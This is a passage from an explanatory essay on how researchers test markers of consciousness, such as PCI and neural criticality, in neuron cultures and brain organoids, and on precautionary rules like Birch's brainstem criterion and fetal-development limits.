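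A simpler explanation for part of the rise in neural complexity is that breaking up the bursts may have raised the limit on how much information groups of neurons can share. Two groups can't share more information than either one carries. If researchers record each group only as active or silent, a group that is active in 5% of the time bins carries at most 0.29 bits per bin, so two such groups can't share more than that even if they always fire together. If they are active in half the bins, the limit is 1 bit. The measure could therefore increase a lot without any change in how the neurons affect one another.

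Colombi and colleagues contrast the 22% rise in their cultures with rises of about 80% in an earlier slice study and about 100% in people between dreamless sleep and waking. The gap between cultures and slices may be smaller, because the rise in the 20 ferret slices, from 0.103 to 0.141, was 37%. Those slices had also received noradrenaline as well as carbachol, while the cultures received only carbachol. Colombi and colleagues propose trying a mixture of drugs. All nine of their cultures received carbachol, so there was no untreated group to show how much PCI drifts over the same period. The experiment is good evidence that PCI rose much less than spontaneous complexity did, but weaker evidence that the wiring was the reason.

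### Why a culture's score can't be read on the human scale

Colombi and colleagues say that PCI values from slices and cultures can't be compared with human values, partly because the techniques and the scale of the recordings differ. One of the nine cultures went from a PCI of 0.22 to 0.35 when it received carbachol. On the human scale, that would be a move from the vegetative range to the minimally conscious one, across the cut-off of 0.31.

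In a person, each entry in the matrix represents the activity of a patch of cortex with a very large number of neurons, which the software estimates from outside the skull. In a culture, each entry represents spikes close to one electrode, and the whole array covers a square about 1.4 millimetres wide. A matrix that describes a few thousand neighbouring cells can have as varied a pattern of ones and zeros as one that describes communication between distant brain regions.

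The score also depends on choices the researchers make. Colombi and colleagues divided half a second into 100 steps of 5 milliseconds, which gave a matrix of 6,000 entries across 60 channels. As the worked example showed, the same simple response can score 0.47 or 0.006 depending on the size of the matrix. The number of pulses also affects the score, which in nine ferret slices averaged 0.092 with 15 pulses and about 0.084 with 30 or more.

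These differences can put preparations in an implausible order. The ferret slices, which kept much of the cortex's structure, scored between 0.10 and 0.14, while the randomly wired rat cultures scored around 0.2. If the scores were on the same scale, destroying the cortex's structure would have made it more complex. Researchers can still compare a culture's scores before and after a drug if they keep the electrodes and settings the same.

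The PCI cut-off of 0.31 was calibrated on people who could report whether they had been conscious, so using identical recording methods wouldn't be enough to make it valid for cultured neurons. Lavazza suggests developing a version of PCI for organoids that stimulates neurons with light and records them with calcium imaging. He would calibrate it in stages, first on adults who are awake, asleep, dreaming or anaesthetised, then on newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids.

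After the first stage, researchers no longer have the reports used to calibrate the scale. With rats, they can use anaesthesia instead, because the animal visibly stops responding and the drug is known to remove consciousness in people. An organoid has no waking behaviour for an anaesthetic to stop. Lavazza acknowledges that finding a valid cut-off for organoids would still be a problem, but he thinks a shared scale could at least allow a rough comparison.

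### Neural criticality and how researchers estimate it

A network is at criticality when its activity is balanced between dying out and spreading without limit. The branching ratio, m, is the average number of other neurons that each active neuron makes fire in the next time step. If m is 0.9, 100 active neurons lead to 90, then 81, then about 73, and the activity fades. If m is 1.1, the activity grows until much of the network is firing, as in a seizure. If m is 1, activity stays level on average. For values below 1, a cascade that begins with one neuron involves 1/(1 − m) activations on average, which is 10 if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99.

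Models suggest that networks near criticality are especially good at storing and passing on information. *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues, 2023) also cites evidence that slow electrical activity in the cortex is close to criticality in conscious states and moves away from it in unconscious ones, which makes criticality a possible marker of consciousness. However, *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* reports that cultures don't always organise themselves into a critical state. It also cites evidence that being slightly below criticality has benefits, so being closer to it is not always better.

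Habibollahi and colleagues estimated criticality from "avalanches", which are cascades of spikes. They added up all the spikes in each 50-millisecond bin and counted an avalanche whenever the total stayed above a threshold. They recorded each avalanche's size S, the number of spikes, and its duration D. In a critical network, large avalanches are rarer than small ones in a regular way, described by power laws:

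- the frequency of avalanches of size S is proportional to S^(−τ);
- the frequency of avalanches of duration D is proportional to D^(−α);
- the average size of avalanches lasting D is proportional to D^β.

The theory also predicts that the three exponents satisfy β = (α − 1)/(τ − 1). If α is 2 and τ is 1.5, for example, β should be 2. If the recordings give 1.7 instead, the deviation from criticality is the difference, 0.3. This check is important because noise can produce power laws without criticality.

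The team used two further estimates. The first was the branching ratio, m. An array records only some of the neurons, so comparing each time bin only with the next gives a biased result, and the researchers instead compared bins one, two, three or more steps apart. Missing neurons weaken all of these relationships by the same factor, while m determines how quickly they weaken as the time between bins grows, so the two effects can be separated. The second estimate used the shape of the avalanches. At criticality, short and long avalanches should have the same profile once rescaled, and the "shape error" measures how far their profiles depart from this match.

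### Cultures at play and at rest

Habibollahi and colleagues applied these measures to DishBrain cultures made with mouse or human cells. They compared sessions of *Pong* with rest sessions, in which the cultures received no stimulation but their activity still moved the paddle. The main comparison covered 192 sessions of play and 116 of rest, from 14 cultures.

The cultures were closer to criticality during play than at rest on all three measures. A classifier that used only these measures distinguished play from rest with up to 92% accuracy, compared with 62% for always guessing "play". Shuffling the order of events in the play recordings raised the deviation from criticality from 0.296 to 0.627, so the result depended on the timing of the activity and not just its amount.

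Sessions closer to criticality also had slightly more hits for each miss. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.24 in size, so each measure accounted for only 2% to 6% of the variation in performance. The very small p-values overstate the certainty for the same reason as in the original *Pong* experiment.

Another set of recordings, from 41 cultures, tested the role of feedback under the same three conditions as the DishBrain follow-up: the standard signals, silence in their place, and no feedback.

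| Condition | Deviation from criticality (0 is critical) | Branching ratio (1 is critical) | Shape error (0 is critical) | Hits per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 2.010 | 0.914 | 0.970 | 0.749 |
| Standard feedback | 0.311 | 0.956 | 0.591 | 0.898 |
| Silence | 0.217 | 0.970 | 0.600 | 0.868 |
| No feedback | 0.414 | 0.960 | 0.621 | 0.787 |

By the simple formula above, this small change in the branching ratio would nearly double the size of a cascade, from about 12 activations at rest to 23 with standard feedback.

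Cultures without feedback were much closer to criticality than resting cultures, but their hit rate was not significantly better. Habibollahi and colleagues conclude that near-critical activity can arise from structured input alone and is not enough for learning. They compare this activity to the movement of bird flocks and insect swarms, which can also be near criticality, presumably without collective thought.

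The evidence that the *structure* of the input matters is weaker. The resting cultures received no stimulation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of structured input from the effect of any input. A better control would deliver the same number of pulses at random places and times throughout a session. If these cultures also moved closer to criticality, the information about the ball would not explain the shift.

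The stimulation might also have affected the estimate of the branching ratio. The calculation assumes that outside input arrives at a steady average rate, but in *Pong* the pulses speed up as the ball approaches. Neurons that merely followed these changes would have similar activity from one bin to the next, which could raise the estimate even if the neurons were no better at activating one another. The agreement among the three measures makes it less likely that the changing pulse rate explains the whole result, but all three come from the same stimulated recordings. The random-pulse control would help here too, especially if its pulses sped up and slowed down as they do in the game.

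### Oscillations in cortical organoids

For organoids, premature babies are a more natural comparison than adults under anaesthesia. In a 2019 study by Trujillo and colleagues, ten-month-old organoids produced oscillations that resembled premature babies' brain activity. According to Lavazza, the oscillations depended on both glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in the cortex, and GABA, the main inhibitory one. The rhythms therefore came from connections between different kinds of neuron, not just from cells firing independently at regular intervals.

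Scalp recordings from a baby and electrode recordings from an organoid look very different, so the researchers compared features of the activity instead of the raw signals. They trained the model on these features in the EEGs of babies between 24 and 38 weeks, then used it to predict the organoids' age.

Lavazza takes the model's success at predicting age to mean that the software found no significant differences between the babies' patterns and the organoids'. That claim is too strong, because predicting age only requires some features that change similarly with age in both. The other features could be quite different. For example, a model that estimated children's ages from their height could also rank growing saplings by age, even though saplings and children differ in most other ways.

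The organoids produced the rhythms without senses or input from deeper brain structures, so the rhythms are less useful as evidence of experience and can't indicate that an organoid has whatever those structures contribute to a baby's experience. This matters especially for pain, because Lavazza thinks fetuses can probably feel it after 24 weeks, which is within the ages the model covered.

Researchers could test how specific the similarity is by giving the model recordings from other tissue, such as flat cultures or organoids grown from mouse cells. If the model estimated their ages equally well, it would be detecting something common to many developing networks. Researchers could also send pulses into organoids at different ages and measure whether the responses become more varied as the rhythms develop. Recording the rhythms alone wouldn't show this, because in Colombi's cultures spontaneous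 activity became far more complex while the response to a pulse changed little.

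## What finding a marker in a simple culture shows

Some researchers have proposed neural criticality as a marker of consciousness, but randomly connected neurons in a dish also come close to it when they play *Pong*. Either criticality is a poorer marker than it seemed, or the cultures are more likely to be conscious. In *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, Brett Kagan, Alon Loeffler, Lomax Boyd and Julian Savulescu (2024) draw the first conclusion and propose testing other markers in the same way. Kagan and Loeffler work for Cortical Labs, which sells such cultures, and Boyd and Savulescu are ethicists.

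### Testing markers from the dish upwards

Researchers looking for markers of consciousness in people find it hard to separate consciousness from the processes that accompany it. A volunteer who reports seeing a face also uses attention, memory, and the brain areas that control speaking or pressing a button. A brain signal that appears with every report could come from any of these.

Kagan and colleagues want to test each proposed marker in cultures, animals and people, and to record where it appears. A marker that appears in a flat culture can't depend on language areas or a layered cortex, because the culture has neither. The researchers think such tests have only recently become worthwhile, because a closed loop can give even a simple culture structured input.

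A culture makes no reports that could confuse the signal, but this also means that researchers have nothing to check the marker against.

Under the proposal, neuroscientists would show which markers simple tissue can produce, so that ethicists don't rely on one that almost any active network has. Neuroscientists would also have an ethical reason to look for markers as their cultures become more complex, and to review an experiment more strictly if any appear.

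Neuroethics usually means the study of how neuroscience affects the values of individuals and society, roughly as *Mind, brain, body, and neuroethics* defines it. Kagan and colleagues use "experimental neuroethics" to mean laboratory work in which researchers make the tissue more complex or change the structure of its stimulation, and find out under what conditions a phenomenon known from humans appears. For example, researchers could fuse a second organoid to the first and check whether the response to a pulse becomes more varied. Such experiments can show what produces a marker, but ethicists would still have to argue that the marker indicates experience and that the experience matters morally.

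### One result, two inferences

The argument about criticality has roughly this form:

1. Near-critical activity appears in flat neural cultures.
2. Flat neural cultures are not conscious.
3. Near-critical activity therefore doesn't show, on its own, that a system is conscious.

Kagan and colleagues say that most people would consider such a simple system non-conscious, and that no evidence exists of morally relevant traits in simple cultures, but they never quite assert that the cultures are not conscious. They also contrast near-critical activity, which needs no complex neural structures, with something "as complex as" phenomenal consciousness. But part of the dispute is whether even the simplest experience needs complex structures. They also need to explain why near-critical activity would be no evidence of consciousness in a culture if it is some evidence of it in a person.

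Their conclusion is modest, since they accept that criticality may be useful in the clinic. Similarly, a pulse is a good sign that a patient is alive, even though heart cells can beat in a dish. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about tests in general. Following commands is good evidence of consciousness in a patient with a brain injury, but might not be in an AI system. Finding a marker in a culture can therefore limit where the marker applies without discrediting it in people.

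The reverse inference keeps the marker and gives up the assumption about the culture:

1. A certain marker shows that a system is conscious.
2. The marker appears in flat neural cultures.
3. Flat neural cultures are therefore conscious.

*What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* comes close to this argument. It compares DishBrain with four kinds of theory, finds that only integrated information theory allows the culture to be conscious, and concludes that it could be. The paper doesn't calculate Φ, but infers that it is above zero from firing rates and responses to the game. Firing rates can't show this, because neurons that have no effect on one another can fire at any rate. The paper also prefers integrated information theory because the other theories don't predict the DishBrain results. But the culture's ability to play *Pong* is consistent with a theory on which it is unconscious, unless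 playing requires consciousness.

Publicity can misstate what finding a marker shows. *Cells in a dish can play games, but are they aware?*, a University of Melbourne news item about the 2024 proposal, says that researchers can observe "which features of consciousness emerge" in simple systems. In the paper, finding criticality in a culture was a reason to doubt the marker, not a sign that a feature of consciousness had emerged.

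When a marker of consciousness appears in a simple culture, one can infer either that the culture is conscious or that the marker is unreliable. Both inferences are logically valid, so the choice depends on whether one was more confident in the marker or in the culture's lack of consciousness.

### The circle

Philosophers have had the same dispute about *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. *The conscious nematode* quotes a summary of a 2020 argument by Elizabeth Irvine and lists three markers that she rejected on the assumption that the worm isn't conscious: having neurons that detect damage, trading off one motive against another, and learning by association. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, object that this is circular. Tests are supposed to tell us which systems are conscious, so rejecting one because a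 worm passes it assumes the answer.

In *New paper in Mind & Language*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews says we can accept that the worms are conscious, reject the particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She favours the last and thinks only a secure theory of consciousness could answer that question. In the meantime, she recommends the working hypothesis that all animals are conscious, because she expects it to encourage research that leads to such a theory.

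If researchers have independent reasons to think that simple cultures aren't conscious, they can conclude without circularity that a marker found in such a culture isn't enough to show consciousness. But if they discard every marker that a simple culture shows, they keep only the markers that simple cultures lack. Researchers who later survey simple cultures will then find none of the accepted markers, even if the cultures are conscious.

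### How the starting credence changes the result

A small calculation shows how much each inference depends on prior beliefs. Suppose that a valid marker appears in every conscious system and no others, while an invalid one appears half the time, whether or not the system is conscious. Before the experiment, a researcher thinks the marker has a 50% chance of being valid and the culture has a 1% chance of being conscious.

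In a hypothetical set of 2,000 equally likely cases, the marker is valid in 1,000 and invalid in the other 1,000. Where it is valid, it appears only in the 10 cases in which the culture is conscious. Where it is invalid, it appears in 500 cases, including 5 in which the culture happens to be conscious. The marker therefore appears in 510 cases. It is valid in 10 of them, or about 2%, and the culture is conscious in 15, or about 3%.

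A colleague who starts by giving the culture a 20% chance of being conscious gets a different answer from the same result. The marker now appears in 200 cases where it is valid and 500 where it is invalid. The culture is conscious in all 200 of the valid cases and in 100 of the invalid ones. The marker's chance of being valid falls only to 200 in 700, or about 29%, and the culture's chance of being conscious rises to 300 in 700, or about 43%.

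| Starting credence that the culture is conscious | Marker found: marker valid | Marker found: culture conscious | Marker not found: marker valid | Marker not found: culture conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 66% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 29% | 43% | 62% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The 0% row shows the inference from criticality for someone who is certain that flat cultures are not conscious. For anyone less certain, finding the marker also makes it more likely that the culture is conscious. Someone who starts with a 1% probability that the culture is conscious can reasonably treat the finding almost entirely as evidence against the marker, but someone who starts at 20% can't.

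Let v be the starting credence that the marker is valid, c the starting credence that the culture is conscious, and f the rate at which an invalid marker appears. After researchers find the marker, the probability that it is valid is

vc / (vc + (1 − v)f).

This is lower than v whenever c is lower than f. The result therefore depends as much on how often an invalid marker would turn up anyway as on the starting credence. If f were 5% instead of 50%, someone who started at 20% would become *more* confident in the marker, raising their credence in it to 80%, and would give the culture an 84% chance of being conscious.

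The formula also helps with a gap in the 2024 proposal. Kagan and colleagues treat a marker in a simple culture as a reason to doubt the marker, but hallmarks in a more complicated one as a reason for closer ethical scrutiny. They don't say how complicated a culture has to be before the interpretation changes. In this model the interpretation changes gradually as c rises, with the same finding becoming a weaker reason to doubt the marker and a stronger reason to worry about the culture.

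The calculation assumes independence, meaning that learning the marker is valid would not, by itself, change how likely anyone thinks it is that the culture is conscious. That is often false for a marker taken from a theory. Someone who accepts integrated information theory will trust a measure of Φ and also expect a culture to have some experience. Suppose the culture has a 38% chance of being conscious if the marker is valid and a 2% chance if it isn't, which still averages 20%. Finding the marker then lowers the chance that it is valid to 43%, rather than to 29% as it would under independence.

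Experts start from very different credences. Croxford and Bayne think isolated organoids have no real chance of being conscious. Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023), in *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, call sentience a probable consequence of an organoid's structure if the organoid keeps receiving patterned input. However, they use "sentience" for the biological capacity behind feeling, not the experience itself, so they can consider sentience probable without considering experience probable.

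### When a marker never appears in vitro

Kagan and colleagues also suggest that if researchers investigate rigorously and find a marker in humans but not in animals or in vitro, the phenomenon it marks may require structures unique to humans.

The marker's absence from a simple culture would show only that the marker depends on something in humans that the culture lacks. It would reveal what consciousness requires only if the marker is valid, which the comparison was supposed to help establish. People also differ from neurons in a dish in size, age, blood supply, wiring and much else, so the absence wouldn't identify which structure the marker needs. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by comparing slices of rat cortex with cultures of rat cortical neurons under the same drugs and pulses.

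Immaturity could also explain why a marker is missing. According to *Organoid Ethical Typology*, any capacity for sentience in an organoid is likely to depend on its size, architecture and maturity. A marker that a three-month-old organoid lacks might appear later, so researchers should test the same tissue repeatedly as it ages.

Another explanation is that the marker is present but the electrodes don't detect it. A laboratory could check this by taking a recording from about 1,000 electrodes that shows the marker and repeating the analysis with only eight of the channels. If the marker disappears, failing to find it in an organoid recorded with eight electrodes is very weak evidence that the organoid lacks it.

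Researchers may also miss a marker because they used the wrong stimulation. If Habibollahi and colleagues had recorded only resting cultures, they might have concluded that criticality requires an intact brain. Even when they analysed the sensory and motor regions separately, they found near-critical activity only during play. Pereira and colleagues would expect the same problem with organoids, since they think organoids lack a kind of "education" through patterned input.

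"In vitro" also covers many kinds of tissue. *Ethical, legal and social aspects of human cerebral organoids and their governance* points out that organoid models differ and have no standard protocol, which makes it harder to identify the proposed neural basis of consciousness in any given organoid. One laboratory's negative result may therefore not hold for another's organoids.

How much weight to give a missing marker depends on how likely the experiment was to detect it if it were present. Suppose the marker is certainly valid and we initially give the culture a 20% chance of being conscious. Not finding the marker lowers that chance to about 2% if the experiment would detect it in 90% of conscious cultures, but only to 15% if it would detect it in 30%. Lavazza expects researchers to make progress with PCI even if organoids consistently give negative results, but that progress depends on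 researchers showing that the method could have produced a positive result.

Some philosophers go further and hold what *Can a marker approach exclude?* calls the "asymmetry view", that a marker can justify attributing consciousness but nothing follows if the marker is missing. Taken literally, this conflicts with probability theory. The credence before a test is an average of the credences after a positive and a negative result, weighted by how likely each result is. If a positive result would raise the credence, a negative one must lower it at least slightly. A weaker version of the view is still reasonable, because the decrease can be tiny when conscious systems usually fail the test. Negro and Mudrik add that most tests assess only whether a system is conscious at that moment.

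### Several independent markers

Scientists also lack conclusive, well-validated tests of sentience in animals. Brown and Birch note in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain* that several authors therefore recommend looking for a wide range of markers. The same approach could help with cultures. In the simple model, a marker has a 75% chance of appearing if the culture is conscious and a 25% chance if it isn't, so each marker that appears triples the odds of consciousness.

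A starting credence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If each independent marker triples the odds, four markers raise them to 81 to 99, or 45%, and six raise them to 729 to 99, or 88%. Someone who started at 20% would reach 95% after four markers and over 99% after six. Enough independent evidence can therefore bring people with very different starting credences close together, though someone who started at exactly zero would stay at zero.

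Markers measured in a culture are unlikely to be that independent. Researchers often calculate them from the same spikes on the same electrodes, so a drug that makes neurons more excitable could affect them all. If six markers always appeared together and were either all valid or all invalid, they would give only as much evidence as one, and someone who started at 1% would end at 3%.

Agreement among markers also doesn't show what they are detecting. Bayne and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a test detects consciousness or something related to it, such as the ability to report. In a culture, the markers might all be detecting just a large number of connected neurons that receive input. Researchers could check this by running the same analysis on a computer simulation of a randomly connected network. If all the markers appeared in the simulation, most people would conclude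 that they detect network activity, though anyone who thinks a simulation could be conscious would object to using it as a control.

### Extending a marker step by step

Bayne and colleagues propose a method they call the iterative natural kind strategy. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is organised. Gold is one, because everything with 79 protons in its nucleus also shares other properties, such as being malleable. If consciousness is a natural kind, its signs should tend to occur together, and scientists can look for the cluster without first agreeing on a theory:

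1. They run several tests on people who can report whether they are conscious, and give more credence to tests that agree.
2. They apply these tests, together with new ones, to a neighbouring group such as unresponsive patients or infants.
3. They use the pattern of agreement to revise their confidence in each test, including its use in the first group.
4. They carry the revised credences over to the next, less familiar group.

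They compare this to the history of the thermometer. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and later used them to correct those sensations. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood extended the scale to kilns, which were too hot for mercury thermometers, by measuring how much pieces of clay shrank. His figure for the melting point of iron was several times too high, and people discovered the error by comparing his method with other methods that covered overlapping ranges.

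It isn't obvious which groups neural cultures most resemble. Bayne and colleagues place organoids further from healthy adults than they place infants, patients or closely related animals. Brown, Paul and Birch (2024), in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, reply that "distance" from healthy adults can mean several things. A culture of human neurons, for example, is close to us in genes and cell types but much further from us in behaviour than an octopus is. Brown and colleagues also say that the work should include a wide range of animals from the beginning. Many tests already exist for animals, which makes it easier to see which results occur together.

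Researchers could avoid some of this problem by measuring a marker within a single species, for example in awake rats, anaesthetised rats, slices of rat cortex and cultures of rat neurons. Differences between species could not then explain the results. But researchers would still have no reports from the rats and no behaviour from the tissue in a dish. If the marker disappeared between the anaesthetised rat and the slice, they would know that the marker depends on the rest of the brain, but not whether consciousness does.

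Validating tests step by step therefore makes circularity less of a problem for patients and perhaps for many animals, because results from one group can correct assumptions about the next. Extending the tests to a flat culture still needs an argument. Negro and Mudrik suggest inferring consciousness in an unfamiliar system only if its structure corresponds to that of a known case in ways that help to explain consciousness. Near-critical activity in a culture corresponds to that in a brain in its pattern of cascades. To meet the condition, researchers would also have to show that such cascades help to explain consciousness in the brain and play the same role in a dish.

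Consciousness may also have no single underlying nature. Birch (2022) argues that on one form of materialism, "phenomenal consciousness" may refer indeterminately to a neuronal property distinctive of mammals or to a more widely shared functional property. Birds might have only the functional property, and cultured mammalian neurons only the neuronal one. If so, there might be no definite answer to whether these cultures are conscious, whatever markers they show.

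### What neuroscientists and philosophers must supply

Neuroscientists can estimate several of the quantities the calculation uses, including how often a marker appears in systems that almost nobody considers conscious and how often their method misses a marker that is present. They can also test whether the errors of different markers are independent. Philosophers have to specify whether "valid" means that a marker proves consciousness or only makes it more likely. They also have to check whether a belief about the culture and a belief about the marker rest on the same theory, because the calculation would otherwise treat them as independent.

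Neuroscientists and philosophers should set the starting credence together, because neuroscientists know how a culture differs from a brain and philosophers can assess whether those differences are reasons to doubt that the culture has experiences. Before the experiment begins, they should write down the credence, their reasons for it and what they would conclude from either result, because a team that waits until it has found a marker can always decide that the marker was invalid.

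## How to act while sentience is uncertain

Two researchers can agree that a culture has a 5% chance of being sentient and still disagree about whether to stop the experiment. They need a rule for how much evidence justifies precautions, and which ones.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a rule of this kind for organoids. Other authors would base a limit on fetal development or look for warning signs in an experiment's design. Some researchers think precautions would do more harm than good.

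### What makes a system a sentience candidate

Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

1. It makes sentience a realistic possibility, which policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore.
2. It is detailed enough to show what might harm the system, and to design precautions and judge whether they work.

A sentience candidate may well turn out not to be sentient. Calling a system a candidate is also partly a value judgement, as Birch acknowledges, because evidence alone can't determine when it becomes irresponsible to ignore the possibility that it is sentient.

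Birch decides which possibilities are realistic by looking for positions that experts should all regard as reasonable, even though they disagree about which is correct. These range from the view that sentience requires brain mechanisms only primates have to the view that a midbrain, or anything that does the same job, such as a structure in the insect brain, is enough. A system is a sentience candidate if at least one reasonable position implies that it is sentient. All the reasonable positions imply that a patient whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working is not sentient, which is why surgeons may remove organs from a brain-dead donor.

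Birch leaves the full version of integrated information theory out of the range. This matters here because no other theory so clearly implies that today's cultures and organoids are conscious. He considers the theory speculative and points out that it would imply that kidney organoids are conscious too. Its supporters may accept that, but they would still have trouble with the second condition, since the theory doesn't yet explain what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant.

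Under the second condition, a culture with a realistic chance of being sentient might fail to qualify as a candidate because researchers understood it too poorly. For example, they might be unable to tell whether the signal after a hit or the signal after a miss was the unpleasant one. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) suggests replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with whether a system is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither". A culture this poorly understood seems a natural investigation priority.

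Once a system is a sentience candidate, Birch considers it reckless or negligent to create a risk of suffering for it without asking which precautions would be proportionate. This requirement falls well short of full protection. Nearly everyone accepts that laboratory mice are sentient, yet the law lets researchers harm them for a good enough reason. It would be hard to justify giving a possibly sentient organoid more protection than a mouse.

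### The brainstem rule

Birch proposes treating an organoid as a sentience candidate, however small it is, if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. The brainstem is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, and it includes the midbrain.

Birch chose the brainstem because rival theories imply that a human can't be sentient without one. According to some, feeling arises in the midbrain. According to others, the brainstem is like a computer's power cable, which has to be plugged in but doesn't run the program. Both views imply that losing the brainstem ends sentience in humans, but Birch relies on the midbrain theories alone for the claim that adding one to an organoid could create sentience. His rule can still appeal to people who reject those theories, because they only have to accept that the theories are reasonable.

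Birch also appeals to consistency. He treats children born with almost no cortex as sentience candidates because of their midbrain mechanisms, and a human organoid connected to a mouse's living brainstem might have the same mechanisms. It would have no body, but nobody can be confident that removing the body while keeping the brainstem would end sentience. The lack of a body would not rule out suffering either, since people can feel pain in a limb they have lost.

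The rule is a sufficient condition for being a candidate, so an organoid that fails it could still qualify another way. It also covers artificial substitutes, which makes it especially relevant to biological computing. A timer that stopped the stimulation every night would give a culture a daily cycle, but only in its input. A pump that alternately added and removed the chemicals the brain releases during waking would be closer to a substitute, because those chemicals change how cortical tissue responds to the same pulse. Engineers might build something like this just to make a culture compute better, and could create a candidate unintentionally.

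### Eight criteria designed for animals

In 2021 Birch led a review for the British government of the evidence that octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient. The team used eight criteria, some about the nervous system and others about behaviour. The table applies them to cultured tissue.

| Criterion | Tissue without a body | How a closed loop could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors that detect harmful stimuli | Only if the laboratory adds sensory neurons | Someone could mistake an electrode for a receptor |
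| 2. Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Not in a flat culture; possible in an assembloid | Software could combine the signals before they reach the tissue |
| 3. Pathways from the receptors to those regions | Possible in an assembloid | A cable could replace the pathway |
| 4. Painkillers or the animal's own chemicals change its response to harm | Researchers can test drugs on the tissue's firing | A drug that dampens all firing would also change how the system plays |
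| 5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Impossible to test without some way to choose | The stronger pulse could win without any weighing |
| 6. Protecting or tending an injured part of the body | Doesn't apply | Software could turn firing into movements of a simulated limb |
| 7. Learning to avoid harm, or to link it with a neutral signal | Possible to test with pulses | Avoidance learning may need no feeling |
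| 8. Seeking out painkillers when injured | Impossible to test without some way to obtain the drug | The drug's direct effect on firing could control the dose |

Of the criteria, a *Pong* culture comes closest to meeting the seventh. But rats' severed spinal cords can also learn to avoid shocks, and Birch doesn't count disconnected spinal cords as candidates for sentience.

Self-dosing with painkillers is usually among the most persuasive signs of sentience in animals. *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (Birch and Browning, 2021) gives the example of an injured animal that learns to dose itself with an opioid. A laboratory could imitate this by letting a neuron culture's firing open a valve that releases a painkiller. But if the painkiller reduces firing, the valve closes until the drug washes out and firing recovers, then opens again. The culture would take regular doses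 whether or not it felt pain, through the same kind of feedback that makes a thermostat switch the heating on and off. At a minimum, researchers would have to show that damaged cultures took more of the drug than healthy ones, and that the damage hadn't simply made them fire more.

By the review's standard, no single criterion is conclusive, but five criteria, each met with high confidence, are strong evidence of sentience. An assembloid with sensory neurons in a well-designed loop could appear to meet five (the first, fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth). This would be weaker evidence than the same result for a crab, because nobody designed crabs to pass the tests. Engineers of a biological computing system choose the cells, the stimulation and what counts as a response, so they can produce the required behaviour one criterion at a time.

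A low score is also hard to interpret. Birch expects behavioural tests to become more useful as organoids gain senses and muscles, but warns that a sentient organoid might fail them because it couldn't coordinate its movements.

### Rules based on animal law

Birch and Browning would regulate some organoids like laboratory animals. Under Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, researchers need a licence for work that might cause suffering. They must weigh the harms against the benefits and show they have considered using fewer animals, gentler methods or a replacement. For organoids, a replacement could be a simpler organoid without brainstem structures. Birch later suggested a new law modelled on the Act might be politically wiser than extending it, since organoids are human tissue, not animals.

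Their 2021 proposal would apply earlier than the brainstem rule. They would regulate an organoid if it had structures that were sufficient for conscious experience on at least one serious theory, even if the evidence for that theory were fairly weak. They mention a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate (a temporary layer under the developing cortex where fibres from the thalamus first arrive). This list is broader than their principle, because a midbrain is sufficient on one of the theories they cite, but they name no theory on which a thalamus or subplate would be sufficient by itself.

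By 2024 Birch required a *functioning* brainstem and sleep-wake cycles before calling an organoid a sentience candidate on these grounds. He had also added a stricter option, which was to ban the creation of particular types of organoid, temporarily or indefinitely, while research on simpler ones continued.

Niikawa and colleagues favour a more demanding rule, that researchers should treat organoids as conscious whenever this is uncertain and denying it might harm them. Browning and Veit (2023) welcome a similar proposal by Zilio and Lavazza. Niikawa and colleagues think that assuming consciousness helps in practice, because researchers can stop arguing about whether an organoid has experiences and ask which kinds it could have. But the assumption may overprotect the organoid unless someone considers how unlikely those experiences are.

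### Limits tied to fetal development

In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu look for a threshold in human development. They cite estimates that fetuses become conscious at around 25 weeks and begin to perceive pain at around 30, and they choose 20 weeks to leave a margin for error. Their stricter limits would begin once an organoid resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus, and they consist of six conditions:

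1. The research is important enough to outweigh the expected harm.
2. Organoids that aren't conscious, or other non-sentient material, couldn't answer the question.
3. The researchers use as few organoids as possible.
4. The organoids have no greater capacity for suffering than the research requires.
5. The design of the experiment minimises suffering.
6. The organoids don't suffer severely for long, unless this is necessary for a critically important purpose.

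Koplin and Savulescu don't propose a complete ban, because they think that only persons have an absolute right not to be harmed in research, and that being a person requires capacities such as rationality or self-awareness. They suggest that, to meet the fourth condition, researchers might even edit an organoid's genes to reduce its capacity for consciousness.

Birch and Browning object that nobody knows when fetuses become sentient. They mention a proposal to treat 12 weeks as the cautious limit, because the first known fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate then. They argue that scientists should look for markers of sentience directly in organoids, instead of inferring it from fetal development, and use the results to improve policy on fetuses, because experiments on organoids are much less restricted.

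Another problem is that an organoid doesn't have a single fetal age. Some cortical tissue already has gene activity similar to that of a fetus near the 20-week limit, but it lacks most of a fetal brain. A committee that looked at gene activity might apply the six conditions, while one that looked at anatomy might not. Koplin and Savulescu call the comparison coarse and want better measures to replace it, so it seems fairest to judge the comparison as a stopgap.

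### The Nuffield Council's warning signs

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics hasn't set a threshold. It wants scientists, ethicists, funders and others to write a framework for recognising possible sentience candidates, and it lists three kinds of factor that the framework might include:

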